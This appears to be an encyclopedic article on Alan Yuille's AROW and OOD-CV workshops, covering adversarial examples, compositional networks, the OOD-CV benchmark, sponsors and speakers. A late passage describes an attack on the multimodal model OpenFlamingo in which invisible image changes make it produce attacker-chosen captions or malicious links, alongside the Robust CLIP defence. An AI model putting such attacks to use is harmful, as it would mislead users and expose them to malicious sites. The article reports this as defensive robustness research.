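# Alan Yuille's workshops on real-world adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization

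## What problem were the workshops set up to address, and who ran them?

Adversarial Robustness in the Real World (AROW) and OOD-CV are two workshop series about why computer vision systems fail on images that people find easy. They ran between 2020 and 2024 alongside the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), two of the field's main conferences. Each workshop at these conferences has its own organisers, who invite speakers, select papers and sometimes run a competition.

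Alan Yuille, a computer vision researcher at Johns Hopkins University, helped organise both series. He has long argued for models that explicitly represent an object as an arrangement of parts.

### Altered pixels and hidden cars

An adversarial example is an input, chosen or altered, that a model gets wrong although a person would not. Much of the research concerns tiny changes to the pixels. Write an image as a list of numbers x, its correct label as y and the model as f. A perturbation-based attack looks for a change δ such that

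f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The p-norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), measures the size of the change δ, and ε is the limit on that size. With p = 2, the norm is the ordinary length of δ. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any single number. A common limit is then 8/255, which means no colour value may change by more than eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute which way to change each value. Attacks also exist for networks whose workings the attacker cannot see.

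*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion paper on what deep neural networks can and cannot do for vision, reproduces a typical example of an adversarial attack. A network correctly labelled a photograph of a king penguin, then labelled it a chihuahua after an attacker added noise so faint that the figure shows it magnified ten times. Yuille's group had proposed a defence that adds small random changes to the input to try to disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen ones, but other researchers soon got round it. Yuille and Liu granted that attackers can fool any vision algorithm, but thought most alternatives to deep networks would be easier to fool.

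A network may correctly label a photograph of a parked car but fail on a second one taken from the same spot an hour later, after somebody has stacked removal boxes in front of the bonnet and a front wheel. A person still sees a car, and nobody designed the boxes to deceive a network. Where the boxes stand, many colour values have changed by half their full range or more. Half the range is about sixteen times the budget of 8/255, so a defence that is perfect within the budget guarantees nothing here.

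Failures of this sort were easy to find in the networks of the time. Yuille and Liu described a test of a sofa detector in a computer-generated room. With the camera on one side of the sofa and raised 30 degrees, the detector's average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) was 1.0. With the camera raised 60 degrees on the same side, the score fell to 0.1. In another test, researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, and the network misidentified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird. Yuille and Liu called this over-sensitivity to context a more serious challenge than the pixel attacks.

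### Two kinds of failure under one name

Training and test images are independent and identically distributed (IID) when both are drawn at random from the same distribution. Test images are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. If nearly every car in the training set is unobstructed, a car partly hidden behind boxes is OOD. A model that still recognises it shows OOD generalization, which means staying accurate on OOD images of the classes it learned. Occlusion by the boxes is a nuisance factor, a property of an image that should not change the model's answer. The organisers of OOD-CV (2022) worked with six nuisance factors: shape, 3D pose, texture, context, weather and occlusion.

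An adversarial failure and an OOD failure answer to different tests. In a perturbation-based attack, the tester takes each image and searches for the change within the budget that does this particular model the most harm:

adversarial error = average over images of max{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} loss(f(x + δ), y).

In an OOD test the tester fixes a new collection of images without consulting the model, then takes a plain average:

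OOD error = average over the new images of loss(f(x), y).

A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a network hardened against every small perturbation δ may still fail to recognize a car in snow.

The organisers deliberately combined adversarial robustness with out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. In *ECCV 2020 Workshop*, the call for papers for the first AROW, Kortylewski (2020) used "real-world adversarial examples" for objects that are partly occluded, or that appear in unfamiliar poses, surroundings or weather. The term did not require an attacker. The call also listed generalization to OOD samples as a topic, and AROW (2022) later listed "out-of-distribution samples or unforeseen adversaries" as a single item. The description of the first OOD-CV workshop in *Workshops & Tutorials* (2022), ECCV's printed conference guide, began instead with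 the IID assumption. It then described viewing conditions "which would not fool a human observer" but do fool networks, the same comparison with humans that is used to define adversarial examples.

The merger is fairly reasonable, because Yuille and Liu traced both pixel attacks and over-sensitivity to context to the finite size of the training data. But it stretches the word "adversarial" somewhat. A photograph of a half-hidden car is just a hard photograph if nobody selected it for its effect on the model. It becomes adversarial in the strict sense once somebody searches through possible positions of the boxes for the one that makes the model fail.

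### The case for looking for the worst images

Yuille had argued for that kind of search two years before the first workshop. Researchers usually evaluate a vision model on a random test set and trust that the set represents what the model will meet later. Yuille and Liu asked how many images there are to represent. If a graphics program draws one object and has 13 settings, such as camera pose, lighting and the object's texture, with 1,000 possible values for each, it can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images.

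They estimate that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year, at 30 per second. A test set of that size would contain one in 10³⁰ of the possible images of a single object in a limited range of backgrounds. Adding objects multiplies the number of possible images, since each object can hide part of another in exponentially many ways.

The argument from the 10³⁹ images is strong where a single rare failure can be a disaster, but much weaker as a complaint about average accuracy. Many of the images are near-duplicates, and the precision of an average depends on the size of the sample, hardly at all on the size of the pool. Ten thousand truly random test images are enough to estimate a model's mean accuracy to within about one percentage point, however many images exist. But such a test misses rare combinations. A failure that affects one image in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing even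 once among the ten thousand. Real datasets are also not random draws from the world, and Yuille and Liu gave the example of driving datasets that almost never contain a baby sitting in the road.

They proposed focusing on worst cases instead of averages. They compared this with game theory, in which a player plans against an opponent, and with aircraft testing, in which engineers look for weak points. In the graphics example, a tester would look for the combination of the 13 settings on which the model does worst.

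The tester has to know which conditions might cause failures. In stereo vision, which recovers depth from a pair of images, researchers had already identified a few hazards, such as shiny or textureless surfaces, and could vary them systematically with computer graphics. Yuille and Liu conceded that such a short list is very hard to draw up for most visual tasks. They proposed broadening the definition of an attack to let the attacker cover part of an object or alter its physical properties, provided that human perception hardly changes. This is a reasonable research programme but only a partial answer, because the search still covers only the operations that a researcher has thought to allow, and somebody has to check that people would recognise the result.

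They also exempted some tasks from the argument. They expected deep networks to be extremely successful on medical images because the surroundings vary little (the pancreas always lies close to the duodenum).

### How the aims shifted

The 2020 call shows Yuille's outlook most clearly. In it, Kortylewski singled out "deep models with structured internal representations" as a promising route to robustness, and added that such models could explain their predictions. The idea matches what Yuille and Liu called compositional models, which build objects out of parts according to rules. Part detectors identify possible parts, and a later stage accepts or rejects each one based on whether the whole makes sense. Such a model can attribute a missing wheel to the boxes in front of it. Compositional models had good results on the distorted, overlapping letters that websites use to block bots, where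 ordinary deep networks did much worse. Yuille and Liu admitted that compositional models are hard to learn. Letters are also very different from street scenes.

Later organisers gave structured models less attention. The 2021 overview of AROW left out the sentence on them and discussed deployment in safety-critical applications instead, though it still included explainable AI among the fields the organisers hoped to bring together. The 2022 list of topics began with robustness to unrestricted attacks, which are not limited to the small budget ε, and ended with "structured deep models and explainable AI". The organisers of AROW (2023) wrote that perturbation-based examples hurt accuracy badly but "remain a gap toward real-world scenarios", repeating the complaint that had motivated the series.

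OOD-CV changed more. The first edition was called a challenge, while CVF's published proceedings list the second as *The 2nd Workshop and Challenges for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Computer Vision* (2023). The ECCV programme lists the third as *The 3rd Workshop for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Computer Vision Foundation Models* (2024). Foundation models are large networks that developers train on huge datasets, often gathered from the web, and then adapt to many tasks. The organisers now wanted to know how these models perform in rare conditions.

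It is hard to say which test images are out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web. The 2022 challenge had avoided this difficulty by fixing the training set.

### Editions and organisers

| Workshop | Conference | Date | Yuille's confirmed role | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AROW, 1st | ECCV 2020 | 23 August 2020 | organiser and speaker | NVIDIA |
| AROW, 2nd | ICCV 2021 | October 2021 | speaker | RealAI |
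| AROW, 3rd | ECCV 2022 | 23 October 2022 | organiser and speaker | FTX Future Fund |
| OOD-CV, 1st | ECCV 2022 | 24 October 2022 | organiser | FTX Future Fund |
| AROW, 4th | ICCV 2023 | 2 October 2023 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| OOD-CV, 2nd | ICCV 2023 | 3 October 2023 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| OOD-CV, 3rd | ECCV 2024 | 30 September 2024 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

It is unclear whether either series continued in 2025 or 2026.

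Twelve people organised the first AROW. Four were from Johns Hopkins: Yuille, Adam Kortylewski, Cihang Xie and Yingwei Li. The others included Andrea Vedaldi and Philip Torr of Oxford, Wieland Brendel of Tübingen and Rama Chellappa, then at Maryland. Kortylewski and Xie handled enquiries, which suggests they did much of the daily work. Yuille was also an invited speaker. In 2021 Li and Kortylewski handled enquiries, and Yuille gave the opening talk.

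*Computer Vision*, the proceedings of the 2022 ECCV workshops (Karlinsky, Michaeli and Nishino, 2023), lists eighteen organisers for AROW, including seven from Johns Hopkins and three from Tsinghua University in Beijing. By then Kortylewski had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany and Xie to the University of California, Santa Cruz. Angtian Wang and Yutong Bai of Johns Hopkins had taken over as contacts. Yuille was again an organiser and a listed speaker.

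OOD-CV had a smaller committee of nine organisers, including Kortylewski, Bingchen Zhao of the University of Edinburgh, Oliver Zendel of the Austrian Institute of Technology and Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley. Yuille was the only organiser from Johns Hopkins. He, Kortylewski and Dawn Song of Berkeley sat on both committees.

Less is recorded about who ran the later workshops. Eight of the nineteen organisers of AROW in 2023 were from Johns Hopkins, but Yuille was not among that year's eight speakers. Zhao is the contact for OOD-CV in 2024. Yuille, Xie and Li also helped to organise *The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* in 2023 at CVPR, the other large vision conference. AROW was thus one of several meetings on robustness that involved the same people.

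### Sponsors and prize money

The 2020 awards were named after the chip maker NVIDIA. They included best paper, runner-up and Female Leader in Computer Vision, which went to Judy Hoffman of Georgia Tech. In 2021 the Chinese company RealAI paid for similar awards and for travel grants.

In 2022, the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed three AROW best paper awards of $10,000 each. The money came through a regranting program in which selected people recommended grants from a budget of their own. In keeping with the purpose of the series, a winning paper had to study threats beyond small p-norm perturbations, such as optimised fog and snow or adversarial patches. The organisers favoured attacks that people can see or that the defender has not foreseen.

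The same program sponsored OOD-CV, where winners and runners-up in three tracks were to share $10,000 in prize money. The competition page for the pose estimation track, ROBIN's *OOD-CV Challenge 2022 (Pose Estimation Track)* (2022), advertised $3,300.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, lists the AROW prizes among its past projects on its field-building page. This suggests that the centre was involved but does not show who recommended the grant. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days after the workshop. Five days later VIS(US) (2022), a visualisation institute at the University of Stuttgart, announced that Jenny Schmalfuss, Lukas Mehl and Andrés Bruhn had won one of the best paper awards for an attack using artificially placed snowflakes. The announcement did not mention money. Who arranged the grant, and whether the winners of either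 workshop's prizes were ever paid, remains undocumented.

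## What did the invited speakers and papers argue?

Yuille spoke at AROW (2021) about adversarial patches and compositional networks, the kind of structured model that the first call for papers had favoured. The titles of two other talks suggest that their speakers also wanted to look beyond standard networks. Wieland Brendel spoke in 2020 on why defending against adversarial examples requires understanding human vision, and Tomaso Poggio of MIT spoke in 2021 on biologically inspired defences. The argument from Yuille's group is the easiest to check because the group had a working model.

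### How a compositional network discounts an occluder

In tutorial slides from the same period, *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks*, Yuille argued that the things that can hide an object vary too much in shape and texture for training images to cover them. One form of data augmentation is to train on copies of images with artificial occluders pasted in. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) found in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* that this helped to a limited extent, but ordinary networks trained this way still did substantially worse on occluded objects than on unobstructed ones.

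An ordinary classifier ends in a layer that combines evidence from the whole image. Kortylewski and colleagues replaced that layer with a probabilistic model of what each position in the image should contain.

1. The earlier layers turn the photograph into a coarse grid. At each position p there is a feature vector fₚ, a list of numbers describing the local appearance.
2. The network compares fₚ with a dictionary of typical feature patterns, many of which resemble object parts such as a wheel. The likelihood of fₚ under pattern k is Lₚₖ = exp(σₖ μₖ·fₚ)/Z(σₖ), where μₖ is the centre of the pattern, σₖ sets how close the match must be and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
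3. Each class has several versions, which roughly correspond to viewpoints. For each version the model stores weights αₚₖ, which express how strongly to expect pattern k at position p. The sum Eₚ = Σₖ αₚₖLₚₖ measures how well position p fits, for example, a car seen from the side.
4. An occluder model uses the same dictionary, but its weights βₖ are the same at every position. The researchers fitted them to natural images that contain none of the objects. Oₚ = Σₖ βₖLₚₖ measures how well general clutter explains the position. (There are several such occluder models, and the network uses the one that fits best.)
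5. The network keeps the larger value at each position and adds them up: score = Σₚ max(Eₚ, Oₚ). The score of a class is that of its best viewpoint.

Cardboard is a poor match for a front wheel, so Oₚ exceeds Eₚ where the boxes are. Oₚ doesn't depend on the class, so a position where it is the larger value for every class adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking. The positions where Oₚ is larger also form a map of the occluder, although the training labels only name the object. A longer follow-up with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), reported gains with three different sets of earlier layers. The most robust versions also learned features that change little under occlusion.

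Yuille's group then tested the model against adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a visible region whose texture and position an attacker optimises, which makes it the hardest possible occluder of its size. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) compared three networks on photographs of objects such as vehicles, with patches covering at most 10% of the image. They also included adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The attack columns give the percentage of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after each attack.

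| Network | Accuracy without attack | One patch from a texture dictionary | Four such patches | One patch optimised pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (VGG16) | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 96.0 | 34.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| Compositional | 98.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.0 |

In his slides, Yuille put the improvement over ordinary networks at an order of magnitude. That is right for attacks that use a single texture patch and for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. For attacks that use four patches and succeed with any wrong answer, the improvement is closer to a factor of four.

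On German traffic signs, the compositional network was only 61.7% accurate, against 95.2% for the ordinary one, because it had trouble distinguishing signs that differ only in their digits. Extra training on the parts that distinguish one sign from another raised its accuracy to 75.9%. Cosgrove and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by running the ordinary network first and switching to the compositional one only when the ordinary network's confidence fell below a threshold, usually 0.95. If a patch made the ordinary network misclassify a sign with confidence above the threshold, the compositional network would therefore not be used.

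Cosgrove and colleagues tested only attackers who could query the network without seeing its weights. An attacker who knows the occluder model and designs patches to get past it is a harder test. Other defences have not done well against attacks designed for them. Carlini (2021) reported in *Deep Learning* that he, Brendel, Florian Tramèr and Aleksander Madry, the last two of whom also spoke at AROW, had evaluated 13 recently published defences and broken all of them.

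Yuille also acknowledged that performance fell as the number of classes rose towards 100, probably because the model represented each object by four viewpoints. In his slides, he called this a good approximation for vehicles but "a terrible one for animals and boats".

### Does anyone use these attacks?

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, wanted researchers to choose different targets. Carlini (2021) scored attacks on three points in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, the slides for his AROW talk that year. The points were a new idea, a real system and a realistic threat model, which means sensible assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Several of the examples had new ideas but failed on one or both of the other points, while an attack on ad blocking passed all three.

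Carlini gave examples of how real systems change the technical problem. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter can submit only a limited number of images and does not know the network's architecture or how the site preprocesses images. A malware author gets almost no queries, and the p-norm of the change is irrelevant because the program has to keep working but does not have to look the same. When judging defences, Carlini cared less about whether one held up than about whether "we learn something new" from it.

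Ludwig Schmidt spoke just before Carlini, on adversarial robustness versus the real world. In *Empirical science of ML*, a set of lecture slides on related work, he noted that thousands of papers vary the algorithm or architecture while few try to improve the training data. This suggests better training data as a remedy, whereas Yuille thought that extra data could never cover all the ways of hiding an object.

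Two speakers addressed the dispute about realism on the same day at AROW in 2023. Mikel Rodriguez opened the programme with lessons from observing real attacks on vision systems, and that afternoon Tramèr asked, "Where are the real-world attacks?" Both can be right if attackers exist but rarely use the methods that researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They pointed to abundant evidence that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and said that security practitioners had therefore not prioritised defences against those methods.

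*Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?*, a talk at the 2021 AdvML workshop, argued that the problem lies in assumptions about attackers that are either too strong or too weak. An attacker who knows every weight of the network is stronger than most real ones, but limiting changes to 8/255 per colour value makes an attacker weaker than someone who can put a sticker on an object.

More recent evidence also favours the simple tactics. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a presentation on real attacks against AI systems, included malicious attacks on the computing systems that host a model rather than on the model itself.

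Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, separated general robustness, robustness to the worst case and robustness to practical attacks. A lack of real attackers is a serious objection to research on practical attacks, but not to research on recognizing cars behind boxes.

One of the winning papers in 2022 suggests that the standard attacks are also a poor guide to natural conditions. In it, Schmalfuss and colleagues used adversarial snow to attack networks that estimate motion in video. They rendered realistic flakes that moved consistently through the 3D scene from frame to frame, and optimised the flakes' positions. According to the abstract that VIS(US) published, the result looked like ordinary snow but did the most damage to methods that had been highly robust to small pixel perturbations. Because the positions were chosen to fool the networks, the experiment gives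 no failure rate for an average snowfall, but it does show that a ranking based on tiny perturbations can mislead.

Another of that year's three awards went to Yaniv Nemcovsky and colleagues. Technion (2022) described their work as using physical patches to attack deep learning systems that navigate by vision.

Patches may be less dangerous in the physical world, however. In *REAP*, Hingun and colleagues (2023) added patches to images of real traffic signs, adjusting each patch for the sign's geometry and lighting. Patches appeared to be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, and success in simpler digital simulations did not predict success under these conditions. The same caution applies to the compositional network's results, since Cosgrove and colleagues inserted their patches digitally.

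AROW's papers only partly matched its theme. Of the 12 papers in CVF's *Workshop on Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2023), four have titles about things that could appear in a camera image without digital tampering: shiny highlights, lens aberrations, weather, and misleading text on an object.

### A theoretical price for robustness

In 2023, Liwei Wang of Peking University discussed how adversarial training often gives good results on attacked training images but much worse ones on attacked test images. Wang's talk was titled "Robust Generalization Requires Exponentially Large Neural Networks", and *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), which Wang co-wrote, proves this claim.

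The theorem covers classification into two classes whose examples lie at least a fixed distance apart. An attacker may move each example by a small amount, measured by a p-norm. The networks use ReLU units, a common kind that output zero for negative inputs. With N training examples of d numbers each, a network with on the order of Nd parameters is enough to classify every training example correctly under attack. But keeping the error low on new examples under attack may require exp(cd) parameters for some positive constant c, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes and ordinary classification is easy. A robust classifier exists in these cases, but no network of moderate size can approximate it.

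The bound depends heavily on the constant c. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072, and the bound would be about 2 × 10¹³ parameters if c were 0.01 but only about 22 if c were 0.001. The theorem therefore shows how the required number of parameters grows with d, but engineers can't use it to work out how large a network to build.

It is also a worst-case result. Some data that meet the conditions require a network this large, but photographs may not be among them. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the bound becomes exponential in k instead of d. Natural images have a lot of structure, so k may be far smaller than d, but nobody knows its value well enough to say whether photographs require such a large network.

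The paper conjectures that the gap seen in practice comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than poor training algorithms. If so, better adversarial training will not close it. A new architecture would not necessarily close it either, because the lower bound extends to any family of models whose VC dimension (a measure of how flexibly they can fit labels) grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. None of this applies directly to large changes such as occlusion.

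### From teapots to chatbots

The best paper of 2020 carried out the kind of search that Yuille and Liu had called for. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rendered 3D shapes from many camera angles and recorded a network's confidence in the correct label:

f(u) = C(R(S, u)),

where S is the shape, u the camera angles, R the renderer and C the confidence. A small turn of a teapot cut the confidence of InceptionV3, a widely used network, from 100% to almost zero. People in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle. Maps of f over two angles revealed "traps", where the network failed in the middle of a region of high confidence.

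Such maps soon require too much computation, because every added setting multiplies the number of images. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore started from a single viewpoint and adjusted a box around it, looking for a large region where the average confidence stayed high and varied little. They evaluated f mainly at the corners of the box. A box in n settings has 2ⁿ corners, or 8,192 for Yuille and Liu's 13 settings, which is few enough for a computer to handle. But this shortcut can miss a trap in the middle of the box, and traps were the most worrying feature of the maps.

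InceptionV3 was less robust than ResNet50, another standard network, although it was more accurate and was trained on the same dataset. Someone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one for a task where camera angles mattered.

By 2023 some authors had moved on to models that generate text. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes images and text as input. Changes to an image too small to see could make the model produce a caption the attacker chose. In their scenario, an honest user asks the model about an image from the web and receives false information or a link to a malicious site. This threat is fairly realistic, since whoever publishes an image controls its pixels. However, the attack used the model's weights, which are public for OpenFlamingo but not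 for most commercial systems.

Hein's group followed up with a defence, *Robust CLIP* (2024). CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and many language models use its image encoder, φ, to process pictures. The group retrained the encoder to minimise

max{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder. An attacked image then gets nearly the same encoding as the clean image had before. The method needs no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one without any retraining of the language model.

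After the workshop, *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) described these models as still vulnerable to attacks through each type of input and across several at once. *Double Visual Defense*, from a team that included Xie, added adversarial training to CLIP's original training and to the later stage in which the combined model learns to follow instructions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) cites both defences, along with newer ones that work while the model is in use.

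Many of the 17 papers in CVF's proceedings of the 2023 OOD-CV workshop are instead about adapting a model to a new kind of image or detecting unfamiliar ones. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues argued that the usual test images for detectors are too easy to recognize as unfamiliar, so the best detectors score almost perfectly. They generated two harder test sets. The first contains images that resemble the training images but belong to none of the training classes, and the second contains images that look different but do belong to one of those classes. Detectors with excellent scores on the usual tests did much worse on these.

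The second set shows a conflict between detecting out-of-distribution inputs and generalizing to them. A car covered in snow is out-of-distribution, so a detector might reasonably flag it, but a model that generalizes well should still classify it as a car.

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Ananthu Aniraj and colleagues compared two ways to reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds: blanking out the background before the image enters the network, and masking it in the network's later features. Both helped when test images had unfamiliar backgrounds, and blanking it out early worked best. Yuille's slides describe a related remedy for networks that rely on blue sky to recognise aeroplanes, which is to use a compositional network that models the object and its background separately.

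### Who came back

CVF's *Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2021) contains 16 papers. The 2023 workshop accepted 12 long papers and six extended abstracts. None of the 2021 papers shares an author with any of the 2023 long papers. The 2023 AROW and OOD-CV workshops also had no authors in common.

A few people contributed in more than one year. Bernard Ghanem, who shared the 2020 best paper award, co-wrote a paper in 2021 and an abstract in 2023, both with Motasem Alfarra. Kanjar De had papers at AROW in 2021 and OOD-CV in 2023. Raquel Urtasun gave talks on self-driving in 2020 and 2021, and Xie spoke in 2021 and 2022.

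Continuity between the two series is easier to find among reviewers and organizers. The programme committee of OOD-CV (2024) had 22 members, four of whom had served on the committee of the first AROW: Kibok Lee, Yulong Cao, Lifeng Huang and Alexander Robey. Robey had also spoken there in 2020. Another member, Salah Ghamizi, had published at AROW in 2021. The link is small, and people who work on robustness would probably meet at other workshops anyway.

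The "Art of Robustness" workshops at CVPR were the closest of these. CVPR lists 14 organisers for the 2023 edition, including Yuille, Xie and Li, as well as Philip Torr and Dawn Song, who had also helped to organise AROW. Carlini spoke at both series, and his *Talks* lists a 2021 talk at AROW and a 2022 talk at Art of Robustness on the crisis in adversarial machine learning. The CVPR series continued with CVPR's *The 4th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2024), on the robustness of foundation models, which was also OOD-CV's subject that autumn.

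## What does the OOD-CV benchmark measure, and what did it find?

The OOD-CV workshop took its name from a benchmark, first called ROBIN, that Yuille, Kortylewski, Bingchen Zhao and others had built. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2021) was designed to measure how much each nuisance factor hurts a vision model when everything else in the photograph is ordinary. Existing tests were poorly suited to this because training on one dataset and testing on another changes many factors at once, and digital noise cannot reproduce a car with an unfamiliar shape. The benchmark appeared at ECCV in 2022.

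### Building the test set

Zhao and colleagues started from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs with labels for each object's class, position and 3D orientation. They kept ten classes of rigid objects: aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, buses, cars, chairs, dining tables, motorbikes, sofas and trains. They dropped bottles and televisions because they could not find enough unusual photographs of them.

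For unusual textures, contexts and weather, the researchers searched the web for an object class together with something unusual, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman". They checked the results by hand and discarded any image that was ordinary, or unusual in more than one way. For shape and pose, they split PASCAL3D+ so that the training and test images shared no shapes or viewpoints, and added more photographs from the web. Three annotators also removed training images that looked too much like the test images.

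Most of the work went into the 3D labels. An annotator picked the 3D computer model that best resembled the object and marked matching points to line the two up. This took about 15 minutes per image and more than 650 hours in all.

The 2022 version has 13,297 images: 8,532 for training, 2,133 for IID testing and 2,632 new OOD images. The new images are spread unevenly across object classes. Only four show buses in unusual contexts, and none show chairs, tables or sofas in unusual weather, so the weather score covers seven classes while the IID score covers ten.

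Models face three tasks. In classification, the model names the object in a photograph cropped to that object, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. In detection, it has to find and name the objects in the whole photograph. The score, mAP@50, is average precision over the classes, where a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. In 3D pose estimation, the model works out which way the object is facing, and the score is the percentage of predictions within π/6, or 30 degrees. The error is the angle of the single rotation that would turn the predicted orientation R into the true orientation R*:

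error = ‖log(RᵀR*)‖ / √2.

### Appearance and geometry

| 2022 version, scores in % | IID | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: ResNet-50 | 85.2 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 |
| Classification: ResNet-50 with AugMix | 87.6 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 75.2 |
| Detection: Faster R-CNN | 72.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 35.6 | 50.7 |
| Pose estimation: standard | 62.4 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
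| Pose estimation: NeMo | 66.7 | 51.7 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 49.8 |

In unusual contexts, the classifier lost only 6.5 points, while the detector lost 37.0. The classifier lost more, 16.0 points, in unusual weather. Zhao and colleagues concluded that detectors rely heavily on context and classifiers do not. The cropping probably accounts for some of this difference, because it leaves little of the object's surroundings in the classifier's input.

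AugMix, a data augmentation method, blends each training image with strongly altered copies of itself. It raised accuracy by 6.0 points in unusual weather and 5.9 on unusual textures, but lowered it by half a point or less on unusual shapes and poses. The researchers therefore separated appearance-based nuisances (texture, context and weather) from geometry-based ones (shape and pose). Their explanation is that augmentation mostly changes how an image looks and leaves the object's geometry unchanged.

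The OOD-CV paper also tested adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand tiny pixel changes. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy in unusual weather, such as snow and fog, by 3.4 points, but lowered it by 2.2 points on unusual poses and 1.5 points on IID images.

### How NeMo estimates a pose

The standard pose estimator treats the task as classification, dividing the possible angles into bins and picking one. This is a problem if the training set has few or no photographs for the right bin. NeMo (neural mesh models) instead uses an explicit 3D model of each object class, a rough mesh with a feature vector at each vertex that describes how that part of the object looks.

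A network first computes a grid of features from a photograph. NeMo then renders the mesh from a candidate angle to produce a second grid, and compares the two. It adjusts the angle step by step to improve the match. Because it can render the mesh from any direction, it can test viewpoints that no training photograph showed.

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, developed the idea further. They replaced the mesh with about 1,100 soft 3D blobs on the surface of a box, and looked for the pose α that maximises

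Σ fᵢ·Cᵢ(α) + Σ maxₙ fⱼ·βₙ.

The first sum runs over the positions i that the rendered object covers, where fᵢ is the photograph's feature and Cᵢ(α) is the rendered feature. The second runs over the remaining positions j, where the model compares the photograph's features with stored background features βₙ. A compositional network similarly assigns each position to either the object or an occluder.

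In the 2022 tests, NeMo beat the standard estimator by 8.2 points on unusual shapes and 11.7 on unusual poses. Their scores on texture, context and weather were too close to separate, because scores varied by two or three points between runs. Adding AugMix to NeMo raised its weather score from 49.8% to 56.7%, which suggests that the two methods can be combined.

A stronger baseline removes most of the 3D models' advantage, however. Jesslen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 for pose estimation, and it got 51.8% of OOD-CV poses right to within 30 degrees, against 51.6% for NeMo and 52.9% for their own model. The 2022 baseline, which started from random weights, averaged about 48%. NeMo still led at the stricter limit of 10 degrees, with 21.9% against 18.0% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. These results, which come partly from people who built the benchmark, make the case for 3D models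 on OOD-CV's pose task look weaker than it did in 2022.

### Two unusual things at once

Real scenes are often unusual in several ways. An unusual pose alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.2% to 73.8%, a drop of 11.4 points, and an unusual context alone lowered it to 78.7%, a drop of 6.5. Together they lowered it by 24.5 points, more than the 17.9 points from adding the separate drops. If each shift independently left a fixed share of the correct answers intact, accuracy would be 73.8 × 78.7 / 85.2 = 68.2%, but it was only 60.7%.

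Zhao and colleagues described this amplification as general across the three tasks, and their table supports that with some exceptions. The joint loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses in 16 of the 18 combinations they tested, though in four of those by less than a point. For detection, pose and context together lowered the score by slightly less than the sum of their separate losses, perhaps because context alone had already halved the score.

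### A larger version, and a different ranking

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the benchmark to 26,181 images, partly by searching in Chinese on Baidu. It also added occlusion by pasting cut-out people, animals and plants over PASCAL3D+ photographs to hide 40–60% of the object. Apart from these digitally altered images, the benchmark uses natural photographs.

The table gives the accuracy that ResNet-50 lost in classification, in percentage points.

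| Nuisance | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Shape | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Pose | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Texture | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Context | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Occlusion | not included | 25.4 |

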